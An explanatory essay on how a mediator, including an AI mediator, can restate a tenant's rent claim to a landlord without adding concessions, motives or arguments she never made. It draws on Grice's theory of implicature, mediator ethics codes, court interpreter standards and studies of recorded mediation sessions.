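# How an AI Mediator Should Restate a Person's Position Without Adding What They Did Not Say

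## What a mediator can add when restating a position

A mediator is a neutral third party who helps people in a dispute reach their own agreement without imposing one. Much of the job is hearing one party's position and restating it to the other, and AI systems built on language models can now do this too. Mediators have always reworded what they pass on, and in doing so they can add a concession, a motive, a firmer claim or a legal consequence that the party never stated. The other party usually has no way to tell. The question is which of these additions, if any, a mediator may make.

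Suppose a tenant tells an AI mediator, "I'd like some of January's rent back. The boiler was out for three weeks, and I may move out in June." The mediator tells the landlord, "She accepts that she owes the rest, blames you for the boiler, and is leaving in June."

The landlord now believes several things she never said, and at least one of them could cost her money. Yet every part of that relay has some basis in her message. "Some" does suggest "not all", and she did mention the boiler and June.

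### What the tenant said

Much of the vocabulary for this comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), which separates what a speaker says from what the speaker conveys by saying it. What is said stays close to the ordinary meaning of the words but still depends partly on context. Someone who hears "He is in the grip of a vice" needs to know who "he" is, when the remark was made, and whether "vice" means a bad habit or a workshop tool. The landlord likewise has to know who "I" is, which January she means, and that "out" means not working. Settling these points adds nothing to her position.

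Theorists disagree about how far the filling-in may go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Implicature* describes the rival notion of an explicature, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson introduced for whatever a speaker communicates explicitly. If someone tells you that Alice ran to the edge of the cliff and jumped, you will assume she jumped off the cliff. The linguist Robyn Carston counts "off the cliff" as part of the explicit message. An opponent can reply that a speaker who knew Alice had jumped up to a rescue helicopter could have said the same thing, and would have misled you without lying. The tenant's message has a similar gap, because she never said that the three weeks all fell in January. That is the natural reading, but if the boiler failed on 20 December and came back on 10 January, her sentence is still true and her claim on January's rent is much weaker.

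An entailment is something that must be true if what was said is true. If the boiler was out for three weeks, it was out for more than two. The word "back" also presupposes that she has paid the rent, much as "again" in "Have you cheated again?" presupposes earlier cheating. That makes "she owes the rest" odd, because the landlord already has the money. At most she could be accepting that he may keep it.

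A commitment is a claim, demand or concession that others can fairly hold a person to. In *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018) measure commitment by how much a speaker loses, directly or in reputation, if her message turns out to be false. The tenant is plainly committed to the three weeks, because the landlord may think worse of her if it was three days. She has made no such commitment to leaving in June. Whether people hold one another to things they only implied is a question for experiments, but a mediator who writes "she accepts that she owes the rest" is already treating what the tenant implied as a commitment.

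### How a hearer gets from "some" to "not all"

An implicature is something a speaker conveys without stating it, and which the hearer works out from the context. Grice's explanation starts from the observation that conversation is usually a joint activity. He proposed a Cooperative Principle, which asks speakers to contribute whatever the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that point, and four groups of maxims under it:

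- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: try to say what is true, and don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Grice's maxims are meant as ordinary good sense about working together. If you are helping me mend a car and I need four screws, I expect you to hand me four, not six. Hearers use the maxims as assumptions when interpreting what a speaker says. By Grice's definition, a speaker conversationally implicates something she hasn't said if the hearer can presume that she is cooperating, her words fit that presumption only if she thinks the unsaid thing, and she expects the hearer to be able to work this out.

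When a tenant asks her landlord for money and then mentions a broken boiler, the landlord easily infers that the boiler is her reason for asking, because the remark would otherwise be irrelevant. In Grice's example, a motorist says he is out of petrol and someone tells him there is a garage round the corner. He can assume that, as far as that person knows, the garage may well be open.

"Some" takes more steps. Asher and Lascarides (2013), in *Strategic conversation*, set them out for a person who asks whether all the students passed and gets the answer "Some passed." Roughly, the hearer reasons like this:

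1. The speaker believes what he said, so he believes that some students passed.
2. He wants to give me an answer to my question.
3. "All of them passed" would have answered it, and he didn't say that.
4. The likeliest reason is that he doesn't believe it.
5. He knows the results, so if he doesn't believe that all passed, he believes that not all did.

Linguists call this a scalar implicature because it depends on a scale of stronger and weaker words ("all", "most", "some"). The fifth step is easy to miss, but without it the hearer learns only that the speaker isn't in a position to say "all". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example where that weaker reading is the natural one. A woman is asked whether she knows if all athletes smoke. She answers "Some athletes smoke", which conveys that she doesn't know about the rest.

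The tenant could have asked for January's rent, a shorter request, but she asked for some of it, so presumably she isn't asking for all of it. That inference assumes she knows what she is asking for, as people generally do. But she may not know what she is entitled to, in which case "some" is closer to "whatever the right amount is". Politeness can also make the word less precise. *Processing scalar inferences in face-threatening contexts*, an experimental paper, reports that a wounding remark like "some people hated your speech" encourages hearers to understand "some and possibly all". Asking a landlord for money is also delicate, but it's a guess that the same effect applies.

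The same kind of derivation would also support inferences that nobody makes. "13% of all athletes smoke" is more informative than "Some athletes smoke", but nobody who hears the vaguer sentence concludes that the figure isn't 13%. Similarly, the tenant didn't ask for a quarter of her rent back, but it would be silly to tell the landlord that she doesn't want a quarter. Critics of Grice conclude that his reasoning looks convincing only where we already know which inference people draw. If they are right, a mediator can't justify relaying an inference just by deriving it.

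### Taking it back

The standard test for an implicature is whether the speaker can cancel it. According to Allott (2018), in *Conversational Implicature*, the speaker can do this explicitly, by adding "but not that" or "I don't mean to imply that". A tenant can say "I'd like some of January's rent back, in fact all of it" without contradicting herself, but she would contradict herself if she said "The boiler was out for three weeks, but it worked the whole time". Context can also cancel an implicature. If the landlord had asked whether she wanted any rent back, "Yes, I'd like some" would answer him and leave the amount open.

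Allott warns that none of the usual tests for implicature is fail-safe, and this one is easy to misuse. Passing it shows only that the words don't entail something, not that the speaker implied it. For example, "I'd like some of January's rent back, but I'm not a vegetarian" passes, although asking for rent back doesn't imply that the speaker is a vegetarian.

Speakers also can't always plausibly deny a suggestion they could have cancelled. Mazzarella and colleagues adapt an example from Grice in which a wife fears her husband is having an affair, and a friend tells her she saw him at the cinema with a woman. The friend knew the woman was his sister and could have said so without contradicting herself. But if she says afterwards that she never meant to suggest an affair, nobody will believe her.

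Communicating through a mediator makes all of this worse for the tenant. If she and the landlord were talking directly, he might ask, "So you're happy to pay for the rest?" and she could say no. With a mediator, she may never learn what he heard and so have no chance to correct it. The mediator has also stated something she left unstated, which is often unnecessary. Grice pointed out that such an implicature usually survives rewording, because it depends on what the speaker said and only rarely on how she phrased it. "She would like part of January's rent back" suggests "not all" just as well as her own sentence, so the landlord can draw the conclusion himself, with the same room for doubt.

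### Why "not all" does not mean "owes the rest"

Even if the landlord is right to hear "not all", scalar reasoning supports only the conclusion that she isn't asking for the whole of January's rent. He can't conclude from it that she thinks she has no right to the whole, or that she accepts his keeping the remainder, so it doesn't justify the relay.

Grice's definition shows why. We can make sense of her request without supposing that she thinks she owes the rest. She may want this over quickly, doubt that she could win more, want to stay on good terms until June, or not have worked out a figure. Any of these would be a sensible reason to ask for "some."

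American evidence law relies on similar reasoning. *Rule 408. Compromise and Offers to Compromise*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, bars a party from using an offer to settle a disputed claim as proof that the claim was valid or invalid. In its notes, the advisory committee says the more consistently convincing reason for the rule is that it encourages settlement. But the committee also observes that an offer may come from "a desire for peace" and involve no concession, and that the strength of this point depends on the size of the offer relative to the claim. That seems right, since someone who offers $950 to settle a $1,000 claim probably thinks he would lose. The tenant named no amount, so the landlord lacks even that evidence. The rule governs what courts may hear, and her opening request isn't quite a settlement offer, but the point about motives still applies.

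Before the rule, people could protect factual admissions made in settlement talks by phrasing them hypothetically or adding "without prejudice". When the House of Representatives proposed going back to something like this, the Senate Judiciary Committee objected that it favoured the sophisticated and set "a trap for the unwary". A tenant who doesn't think to add "and I'm not conceding the rest" is in much the same position as the unwary negotiator.

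Grice's assumptions are also least reliable in disputes. Deriving "not all" requires the speaker to share the hearer's goal of getting a full and true answer, and Asher and Lascarides object that people also talk in order to bargain, bluff and mislead. In their example, Janet's jealous partner asks whether she has been seeing Valentino, and she replies that Valentino has mononucleosis. Anyone would hear a "no", but her partner would be unwise to rely on it. Asher and Lascarides call an implicature safe when people can reliably treat it as a matter of public record, and this one isn't safe. Hostile speakers can still imply things, as when an interrogator tells a prisoner to enjoy his last cigarette, but listeners can rely less on what is implied. Allott cites a cross-examination in which the defendant, asked whether something happened on many occasions, answers "Not many". Rather than assume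 she means a few, counsel asks "Some?" and waits for her to say yes.

### What she meant and what he heard

Speakers imply and hearers infer, though people often use the two words interchangeably. A hearer can infer many things from an utterance, such as where the speaker grew up or whether she is tired. On Allott's account, these are implicatures only if the speaker intends to convey them openly. An employee who fakes a croaky voice to be sent home wants his boss to infer that he is ill, but he hasn't implicated it, because he doesn't want the boss to notice that intention.

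The most obvious ambiguity in the tenant's message is her mention of June. The landlord may hear it as a threat, but she may have meant it as a courtesy, or as a reason to settle the money soon. According to Grice, when several explanations would make sense of a remark, the speaker implicates only that one or another of them holds, and the list may be open-ended. A mediator who picks one explanation makes the message more definite than it was.

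Saul (2002), in *Speaker Meaning, What is Said, and What is Implicated*, distinguishes utterer-implicature, which is what the speaker thinks she is getting across, from audience-implicature, which is what the hearer takes her to be getting across. The two differ in one of Saul's examples, where a professor writes a reference for Felix, an excellent philosopher, mistakenly believing that Felix is applying for a job as a typist. The professor praises his typing and punctuality, but the letter goes to a philosophy department, which reasonably concludes that Felix must be a terrible philosopher, even though the professor implied no such thing.

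"Blames you for the boiler" looks like the same type of mistake. The tenant may think that the breakdown was nobody's fault and that they should still pay less for the three weeks without a boiler. But a request for a refund after a breakdown can sound like an accusation, especially to the person who owns the boiler.

Wayne Davis, a philosopher and critic of Grice, thinks that what a speaker implies depends entirely on the speaker's intentions. He accepts the odd consequence that if Carl says he feels sick and Diane answers that a flying saucer is nearby, she may well have implicated that the doctors on board could help him. Saul finds this hard to believe and reads Grice as giving neither side full control. On that reading, what a speaker implicates depends on what the hearer would have to assume, whatever the speaker hoped or the hearer happened to conclude. If Davis is right, the tenant's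 honest account of what she implied settles the question, whereas on Saul's reading it is very good evidence, but the landlord could sometimes reply that her words didn't convey what she hoped.

### The additions in order

The things a mediator might add can be put in a rough order, from those closest to the tenant's words to those furthest away.

| Addition | What the landlord might read | What it depends on |
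|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The boiler was out for more than two weeks. | Her words alone |
| Implicature | She is asking for part of the rent, because of the boiler. | Her words, the context, and her being cooperative |
| Changed certainty | She is leaving in June. | Treating "may" as "will" |
| Guessed motive or interest | She blames you. Or: she wants to know that repairs will be quicker. | A theory about her state of mind |
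| Logical or legal consequence | She is claiming that you broke your duty to repair. | Further premises, such as the terms of the lease or the local law |
| Improved argument | A flat with no heating is worth half the rent, so she should get half of those weeks back. | The mediator's own reasoning |

A restatement can stay close to a person's words and still do harm. Changing "may move out" to "is leaving" alters very little of the wording, but it could lead the landlord to start looking for a new tenant. It also reverses something the tenant conveyed, since "may" normally suggests that she isn't certain. By contrast, the invented argument at the bottom of the table might get her more money than she would have thought to ask for. Even an entailment can mislead. If she wants some of her rent back, then she wants at least a penny of it back, but a landlord who hears "she wants at least a penny"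 will think that a penny might be enough.

Which of the additions in the table someone may make also depends on whom they work for. An advocate, such as a lawyer or a tenants' adviser, speaks for one side and is supposed to improve its case. A delegate also speaks for one side and may have authority to make offers or concessions in its name. If the tenant's lawyer writes that the landlord broke his duty to repair, the landlord knows the lawyer represents the tenant and gives the claim less weight. A mediator serves both parties, so the landlord has reason to take the mediator's restatement as a plain report of what the tenant thinks. An invented concession therefore does more damage coming from a mediator, and an invented argument uses the skill of someone who is supposed to be neutral to help one side.

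There are five main views about what a mediator should do:

1. The mediator should keep to the person's words and let the other party draw the conclusions.
2. The mediator should convey what the person meant, and the interests behind it, even where the words fell short.
3. The mediator may attribute to the person whatever follows from what they said, whether or not they noticed that it follows.
4. The mediator should give the position in its strongest and most reasonable version.
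5. The person should decide, by checking the restatement and correcting it before the other party sees it.

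## The view that a mediator should keep to the person's words

Under the first view, the mediator has the least to do. It repeats the tenant's words to the landlord, including qualifiers such as "some" and "may", and he interprets them as he would if she had spoken to him directly. If he wants to know whether she accepts paying the rest, he can ask.

### Whose position it is

The argument is that the position belongs to the tenant, so she should decide what to ask for and what to leave unsaid for now. A mediator who tells the landlord that the tenant accepts owing the rest has made a concession for her without asking, and she bears the consequences.

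A concession added by the mediator is also hard to undo. If she protests that she never conceded anything, the landlord has already heard otherwise from someone with no obvious reason to make it up, so her denial will sound like a change of mind. If the mediator instead leaves out a concession she meant to make, she can usually make it the next day, although a landlord who thinks she wants everything might stop talking to her. Still, adding a concession is generally easier than withdrawing one, and that is probably the best reason for an unsure mediator to say less.

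She may also be vague on purpose. Perhaps she said "some" because she wants the landlord to name a figure first, and "may move out" because she wants him to wonder whether she will. Or perhaps she was just typing quickly. The mediator can't tell which from her words, and if she was being vague on purpose, a more precise version reveals what she chose to withhold.

Mediators' ethics codes support much of this reasoning. The best known in America may be the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) of the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution. The Pennsylvania Bar Association adopted it as recently as May 2025. Its first standard is self-determination, meaning "a voluntary, uncoerced decision in which each party makes free and informed choices". Mediators may not undermine this to get a higher settlement rate. An invented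 concession undermines the landlord's self-determination as well as the tenant's, because he can't make an informed choice about an offer she never made.

The second of the Model Standards requires impartiality, defined as freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice. Mediators must avoid even the appearance of taking sides, and must withdraw if they can no longer be impartial. Adding a concession to the tenant's position favours the landlord, while adding an argument favours the tenant, so either addition looks like a breach. A later provision forbids mediators from knowingly misrepresenting a material fact.

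Still, the Model Standards don't require a mediator to keep to a party's words. The preamble lists clarifying issues and identifying interests among the purposes of mediation, and both are hard to do by repetition alone. The code therefore supports the reasons for this view more than the view itself.

The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 518* (2025), which covers lawyers who act as mediators, comes closer. According to *The Mediator's Tightrope*, a commentary from the dispute-resolution organisation CPR, the opinion rules out "any inappropriate gloss" when a mediator describes one party's position to the other. The word "inappropriate" leaves open which glosses are acceptable, which is what the five views disagree about. The opinion is more helpful on false statements. The Daily Journal's *ABA closes loophole* explains that a lawyer-mediator may accurately pass on something untrue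 that a party said, but may not lend it credence. So if the mediator has seen a repair bill showing that the boiler was out for three days, "She says it was three weeks" might be acceptable, but "It was out for three weeks" would not.

### What court interpreters do with ambiguity

Court interpreters work under some of the strictest rules of anyone who relays speech for a living. In California, they must interpret "without embellishing, omitting, or editing", and the Judicial Council of California's *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2025) applies this rule in detail. An interpreter may not change "20 kilos" to pounds or "gentleman" to "guy". If a lawyer misspeaks, the interpreter translates the mistake.

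The Judicial Council tells interpreters to keep any ambiguity in the original. If the other language forces a choice, they must ask for clarification before they interpret. In the 2013 edition of its guide, the council explained that ambiguities may be intentional. A lawyer who asks "Where did the car hit you?" might mean the place on the road or the part of the body. An interpreter who can preserve both readings should do so, and leave it to the opposing lawyer to object. A mediator who followed this rule would leave the timing of the tenant's three weeks open or ask her about it, rather than assume they all fell in January.

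The 2013 edition also warned interpreters against supplying what seems to lie "between the lines". Even "yes, I did" adds something if the witness only said "yes". Interpreters shouldn't insert "I think" or "probably", or make anyone sound more articulate or logical than they were. This matters because judges and juries rely on the interpreter's version to decide how credible a witness is and how sure she sounds.

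Interpreters can keep to what a person said without translating word for word. Nevada Courts' *Code of Professional Responsibility Commentary* (2025) forbids any addition, omission or alteration, but also describes literal translations as inappropriate when they distort the meaning. California's interpreters replace an idiom with an equivalent one where they can find it. They preserve the content of what someone said, along with its tone, gaps and degree of confidence, and under a sensible version of this view a mediator should do the same.

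The comparison with court interpreters has limits, though. If a witness's answer is unclear, a lawyer can follow it up straight away, whereas a landlord reading a message on his phone has to send a question back and wait. Courts also use interpreters because the listeners don't share the speaker's language. The tenant and the landlord presumably do, so if an AI mediator never changed anything, she could reach him faster by emailing him herself. Someone who favors keeping to her words can reply that the mediator can still help by, for example, asking her what she wants and carrying his questions back to her.

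### Reflecting without reframing

Transformative mediation, which Robert Bush and Joseph Folger introduced in 1994, applies a similar rule to people in conflict. It aims to improve how they deal with each other, whether or not they settle. Its mediators use reflection more than any other technique, repeating back what a person has just said in words close to the person's own. Garcia and Cleven (2024), in *How Reflection Works in Transformative Dialogue/Mediation*, quote the advice of Bush and Sally Pope to do this "even (or especially) when language is strong, loud, negative". Mediators of other schools often reframe, changing the wording to make agreement easier, but a transformative mediator shouldn't soften a statement or leave parts of it out.

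A reflection is mainly for the speaker, although the other party is also listening. It lets her hear what she said and correct or add to it.

Garcia and Cleven analysed a video recording of a Zoom meeting, turn by turn. It was a planning meeting rather than a dispute. A trained facilitator, whom the researchers call Nora, was helping a non-profit's steering committee prepare a public conversation about race and trauma. Across the 13 reflections the researchers found, she mirrored speakers' words, substituted words of her own, and omitted parts of what people had said.

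All three appear in Nora's reflection of what Rena, a committee member, said. In a long and halting turn, Rena said that past events had brought rewards, that she expected the same again, and that the challenge was how to present the topic and gather an audience. Nora repeated several of Rena's words, including "opportunities", "rewards" and "easy", but left out the audience. She also said that Rena could "imagine" the rewards coming again. When Nora said that the challenge was how to get there, Rena said "yep". Nora then added "how to present this topic", and Rena steered her back to "how to get there from here". Nora repeated that phrase and called on the next speaker.

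Rena had twice talked about how to "present" the event, so Nora's words were faithful, but the emphasis was still wrong. The word "imagine" is a more doubtful case. Garcia and Cleven think it captures the uncertainty in Rena's voice well, and it may, but Rena had also said "I expect", which is stronger. She did not object to the change.

Another participant, Leo, talked about how hard it is for African American men to admit to trauma, and wondered how to reach his peers. In her reflection, Nora suggested that he was perhaps a "role model" or "representative". Leo had used neither term, but he nodded along and answered "absolutely".

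Participants corrected two of the 13 reflections and agreed with the others. Garcia and Cleven take the agreement as evidence that Nora's substitutions were accurate, although they acknowledge that substituting and omitting partly contradict the theory she was trained in. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a friendly meeting it's easier to say "yes" than to quibble over a word. We also can't establish from one facilitator and 13 reflections how often people in a real dispute would leave an error uncorrected. But if someone with Nora's training still replaced and omitted some of the participants' words in such a calm setting, other mediators probably do too.

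### Why the words aren't enough

Quoting someone exactly can mislead if the mediator leaves out the context. If the tenant had said "some" only because she was asked whether she wanted any rent back, a landlord who saw her answer without the question would think she wanted only part of it. Court interpreters have less trouble with this because everyone in the room hears the question too.

Choosing what to relay causes a similar problem. The tenant's message is two sentences long, but people in disputes can talk for an hour, and a mediator who relays anything shorter than a transcript has to decide what matters. Reordering even two sentences can change their tone. "She may move out in June. She'd like some of January's rent back" sounds more like a threat than the original did, although the mediator has added nothing.

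Court interpreters interpret everything, so they don't have to choose what to pass on, but a mediator often does. Under the Model Standards, a mediator may not pass on anything learned in a private session without the consent of the person who disclosed it. A tenant whose messages to an AI system are hidden from the landlord is presumably in something like a private session. If she mentioned June only to explain why she was in a hurry, quoting her to the landlord without her consent would breach confidentiality, even if the quote was exact.

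A person's words may include an insult. Suppose the tenant had written, "Tell that crook I'd like some of January's rent back." A court interpreter would have to translate "crook", because jurors judge a witness partly by how she talks. The landlord only has to decide whether to pay. A transformative mediator would also repeat the word, but the tenant would be there to hear it and could take it back. If an AI mediator sends the insult to the landlord's phone, she doesn't get that chance, and he may stop reading before he reaches the request.

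Leaving out "crook" also has a drawback, because the landlord will think she is calmer than she is. The obvious solution is to ask her whether she wants to send the word. Mediators of almost any school would probably agree, but the relay is then fair more because she approved it than because it stays close to her words.

### Interpreters who add things

Outside the courtroom, some interpreters depart from the speaker's words routinely, and the results can be good. Gavioli and Baraldi (2026), in *On transformative relaying*, studied 400 recorded encounters in women's health services in northern Italy. So-called intercultural mediators interpreted there between Italian clinicians and migrant patients who spoke Arabic or English. The researchers looked for three practices that Garcia had identified in earlier research on disputes:

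- Paraphrasing: the mediator restates what someone said, with small changes that make the main point clearer.
- Revoicing: the mediator goes beyond what the person said, and addresses the result to the other party to get a response.
- Replacing: the mediator stops representing the person and speaks in their place.

They found all three. In one example of paraphrase, a gynaecologist asked a patient from Ghana whether she had an "STP", an abbreviation for a temporary resident's health card. The mediator called it the "hospital card" and then "the temporary white one", and the patient could answer. A strict interpreter would have kept the abbreviation and waited for her to ask what it meant.

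Revoicing went further and could add to what the speaker had said. When a midwife remarked that a pregnant woman and her husband hadn't collected some test results, the mediator turned this into a question for the woman and added a possible excuse the midwife hadn't mentioned, "your husband was at work". The real reason was that the woman's daughter had been ill, but the wrong guess made it easy for her to say so and took some of the pressure off her for not having gone.

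In one example of replacing, a midwife said that a patient was "too late" for a routine glucose test. The mediator, drawing on long experience at the service, then spent 18 seconds explaining why to the patient and her husband. The explanation seems to have helped, and the midwife used the time to fill in the patient's record. Gavioli and Baraldi still see a drawback, because the clinician loses the chance to be the one who helps.

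The published examples do not show that a mediator in a dispute can do the same. They cover only what clinicians told patients, and they illustrate the practices without measuring how often an addition was wrong. Clinicians and patients also mostly want the same thing. Gavioli and Baraldi report Garcia's finding that, in disputes, replacing a party put pressure on one side and made the mediator less neutral.

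The two guesses also differ in who can catch an error. The mediator said "Your husband was at work" to the patient, who knew whether it was true. "She blames you for the boiler" is a guess about the tenant, but the mediator says it to the landlord, who doesn't know whether she does. The tenant is more like the Italian clinicians, who, as Gavioli and Baraldi point out, were unlikely to correct a rendering in a language they hadn't fully mastered. The study is a good argument for letting mediators explain an abbreviation, but a much weaker one for letting them guess at an absent person's reasons.

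### What the landlord would read

A mediator who kept to the tenant's words, in the sensible version of the view, might write to the landlord:

"Your tenant would like some of January's rent back. She says the boiler was out for three weeks and that she may move out in June."

The mediator has changed the pronouns. It has also added "she says" so that the landlord doesn't think the mediator has checked the claim about the three weeks. It doesn't put "because" between the rent and the boiler, since the tenant didn't and the landlord will make the connection anyway. The landlord still doesn't know how much she wants, whether the three weeks were all in January, or why she brought up June. If he writes back "How much is some?", the mediator asks her.

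## The view that a mediator should convey what the person meant and why

According to the second view, the mediator should spare the landlord from having to write back. A restatement is good if he understands from it what the tenant wants and why, even if that requires words she didn't use.

### How the point gets lost

People leave a lot unsaid because they expect the listener to work it out. In Grice's example, someone tells a driver who is out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. If you repeated that remark to a person who didn't know about the petrol, they would learn where a garage is but not that the speaker was offering help.

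The mediator could lose the tenant's point in the same way. Suppose the mediator had asked her whether she would take a discount on future rent instead, and she had answered, "I may move out in June." She is politely saying "probably not", since a discount is worth little to someone who is leaving. But the landlord never saw the question, so if the mediator tells him only that she may move out in June, he won't learn that she probably doesn't want the discount.

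For a single question, a mediator who keeps to people's words can pass on the question along with the answer. In a long conversation, though, what a remark implies may depend on a dozen earlier ones, and a mediator who isn't sending the whole transcript has to say what the remark meant. Grice observed that an implicature usually survives rewording, but the landlord still needs the context as well as the words.

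This is a good argument for spelling out an implication that the speaker clearly intended and the listener would otherwise miss, but it gives little reason to spell out "not all", which the landlord can infer himself.

### Positions and interests

Roger Fisher and William Ury made the second argument for this view famous in their book on negotiation, *Getting to Yes* (1981). A position is what a party demands, and an interest is why they want it. Two positions can be incompatible even when the interests behind them aren't, so parties who argue only about positions can miss a deal that would suit both sides.

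Mediators often use a story about an orange to explain why a person's reasons matter. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) heard it from Ella, one of the 21 professional mediators they interviewed for *MedAIting with the Mediators*, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates. Two people want the same orange, and the obvious compromise is to cut it in half. But if one wants the pulp and the other wants the rind, each can have all of the part they want. The mediator finds this out by asking why they want the orange.

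The tenant's dispute might have a solution of this kind. Perhaps she needs money for a move, and the landlord's main worry is an empty flat in June. Then he could pay her something now in return for a firm leaving date, which neither of them has proposed. If the mediator passes on only her demand and his refusal, they may never think of it.

The orange is a convenient example. In a dispute about rent, part of the conflict is about the money, and he loses whatever she gets back. The bigger problem for this view is that the two people in the story explain what they want the orange for, so the mediator doesn't have to guess.

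Most of the 21 mediators also work this way. Seventeen used open-ended questions, and five used "looping", which means reflecting and summarizing what people say to bring out their underlying interests. One mediator, Caleb, imagined a person who says "I need the temperature turned down" when the emotion behind the request has to do with an uncle who died of pneumonia three years ago. Nobody could work that out from the request. Caleb prefers to meet people privately first, so that they can tell him. Interest-based negotiation therefore gives a mediator a strong reason to ask the tenant why she wants the money, but a much weaker reason to tell the landlord why.

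A mediator who does learn the reason still can't assume they may share it. Thirteen of the 21 hold private sessions with each side, and Mae, who mediates small claims and workplace disputes, said these let people talk without admitting anything in front of someone they don't trust. So a mediator may know a party's interests only because the other party wasn't there to hear them.

Ana, a divorce mediator, said that some of her clients have suffered domestic violence and will knowingly give up things they could win in court because they want to get out of the marriage quickly. Wanting to leave quickly is an interest in Fisher and Ury's sense, and a husband who learned of it would know that he could offer less. The stakes are lower for the tenant, but if the landlord hears that she needs the money before June, he can simply wait.

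Keeping quiet about interests also has a drawback, because some positions are bluffs. Garcia Ayala and colleagues imagined an AI agent that displays each side's demands on a screen during a business mediation. They concluded that if a lawyer made an extreme demand for show, the agent would faithfully display it and so make it look as serious as what the clients actually needed. The human mediator could exclude the demand, but only by visibly taking sides. Nobody had built such an agent, but a mediator relaying messages has the same choice between repeating a bluff, which helps the person bluffing, and calling it a bluff, which attributes a motive to that person.

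### Softer wording

Mediators often reframe what a party says to bring out interests and make it easier for the other side to hear. This is normal practice in facilitative mediation, the most common kind, in which the mediator runs the process and the parties decide the outcome. Angela Garcia, a sociologist who has spent decades recording and transcribing mediation sessions, describes a training video about a supervisor and one of his managers in her 2019 book *How Mediation Works*. The mediators paraphrase each man's complaints more constructively, help both men express their underlying interests, and write the problems on an easel where everyone can see them.

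Ivy, another of the 21 mediators, would like an AI tool to do some of this work. She imagined a "tone-meter" that would detect heated messages and make them brief, informative, friendly and firm. Her example was a message from one parent to another:

- Before: "screw you, you know you were supposed to pick up the kids"
- After: "we need to talk. I thought you were picking up our child"

The second version is friendlier and easier to read, but it is less firm because it drops the accusation along with the insult. In the first message, the other parent had agreed to collect the children, knew it, and didn't do it. In the second, the writer only expected the other parent to collect them, and may have mixed up the days. If the other parent replies "No, it was your turn", the writer has already half conceded the point.

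Reframing can remove an insult and keep the accusation. "You were supposed to pick up the kids, and I'm angry that you didn't" leaves out "screw you" but keeps the complaint. It also names the anger, which the insult made fairly plain. A sensible rule might be that a mediator can change how a complaint sounds but should keep its content, including who did what and how sure the person is about it.

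*Dispute Resolution Without Disputing* (Garcia, 1991) includes a transcript of a real session in which a divorced father's complaint was nearly lost. He was listing recent weekends he had given up to his ex-wife when the mediator said, "It sounds like your flexibility is working?" After almost a second, he answered, "Right! But it's infringing upon my time!" The mediator suggested the word "compromise" and soon moved to another subject.

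The mediator was probably trying to prevent a quarrel. The father had started addressing his ex-wife directly, and Garcia interprets the question as an attempt to get him talking to the mediator again. But the father had come with a grievance, and the mediator had restated it as a success. He was able to raise the grievance again because he was in the room. If the mediator had sent the same sentence to his ex-wife's phone, she would have read that he was happy with the arrangement.

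Garcia's main finding also suggests that a mediator who relays messages may need to soften them less. She studied nine sessions run by trained volunteers in California in 1987 and asked why the parties argued so little. Much of her answer is that they talk to the mediator instead of to each other, so nobody has to deny an accusation immediately. Only 25 of the 321 accusations she counted addressed the opponent as "you". She compared the sessions with other researchers' findings on everyday arguments, so she didn't isolate the effect of taking turns. But a landlord and tenant who communicate through an AI mediator are already apart, and whoever receives a message has time to calm down before answering.

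### From rephrasing to arguing in someone's place

Mediators also differ in how far they go beyond a party's own statement. Garcia (1995), in *The Problematics of Representation in Community Mediation Hearings*, found that some only rephrase, restate or elaborate a position, while others take the party's place in the negotiation and argue for them. Her 2019 book describes a range of practices. Paraphrases, summaries and "upshots", in which the mediator says what a party's story amounts to, stay closest to the party's own statement. Revoicing and replacement, which Gavioli and Baraldi also found in the Italian clinics, go further from it.

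A landlord-tenant session among the 1987 recordings has a good example of rephrasing. The tenant, who was behind with her rent, had said she couldn't make the payments "at this time". The mediator recalled this answer, offered to rephrase it as a question, and asked if it meant she couldn't pay $1,165 a month. The tenant said "Yes it does" and, after a pause, added "At this time."

The mediator repeated the qualification, then dropped it in the next sentence. The omission matters because a landlord might give a few months' grace to a tenant who is short of money now, but is more likely to want her out if she will never be able to pay. Because the mediator had asked her a question, the tenant could agree and restore the qualification in the same reply.

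*Disputing Neutrality* (Garcia, Vise and Whitaker, 2002) analyses a small-claims session that provides an example from the other end of the range. Sheila said she had lent a CD player and $250 to Doreen, her co-worker, and had got neither back. Doreen denied having the player or ever borrowing the money. When Doreen said Sheila had last lent her the player months ago, the mediator answered, "Sheila says she has something on a tape!"

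This accurately reported what Sheila had said. She had offered a recording of a phone call in which, according to her, Doreen's boyfriend admitted that they still had the player. But the mediator used her claim as a rebuttal, when Sheila was there and could have made the point herself. Doreen then asked what day the recording came from, and the mediator had to say "I don't know." A practical drawback of arguing in someone's place is that the mediator takes over the claim without the knowledge needed to defend it.

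An AI mediator writing to the landlord always speaks on the tenant's behalf, so it is already revoicing her, and it could easily begin to replace her. Suppose the landlord replies, "She could have used an electric heater." The mediator might answer at once that a heater wouldn't have given her hot water. This is a reasonable point, but the tenant hasn't made it, and she may have had hot water the whole time. The mediator should relay his remark to her instead.

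Garcia's conclusions lean against the far end of the range. Kenny (2021), reviewing the 2019 book in *Inside mediation*, writes that parties have the most autonomy when they get the most chances to represent their own positions. A mediator can also influence the outcome without attributing any words to a party. Garcia's chapter *Mediator Representation of Disputants’ Positions* (2019) gives the example of deciding when to change topic, as the mediator did with the father and his weekends.

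### Doreen's complaint

Doreen eventually accused the mediator of bias on camera. People who think a mediator is unfair very rarely say so during the session. The mediator, who had several years' experience, told the two women that nobody had accused her of bias before. She argued with Doreen about whether the accusation was true, then ended the session.

Doreen gave two reasons. The mediator had kept telling Sheila how stressful things must be for her, and had given Sheila two turns to talk. The first reason is about the mediator's restatements. While telling her story, Sheila said that she and Doreen had been friends and that she just didn't understand it. The mediator replied, "It must really frustrate you." This turned Sheila's bewilderment into frustration with Doreen, who hadn't yet had a chance to speak.

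When Doreen's turn came, she said that she had five children and three grandchildren and that Sheila "was putting all this stress on me". The mediator told her that she was repeating herself about the tapes and asked if she had anything new to add. The mediator did not acknowledge Doreen's stress, despite having attributed to Sheila a feeling that Sheila hadn't named.

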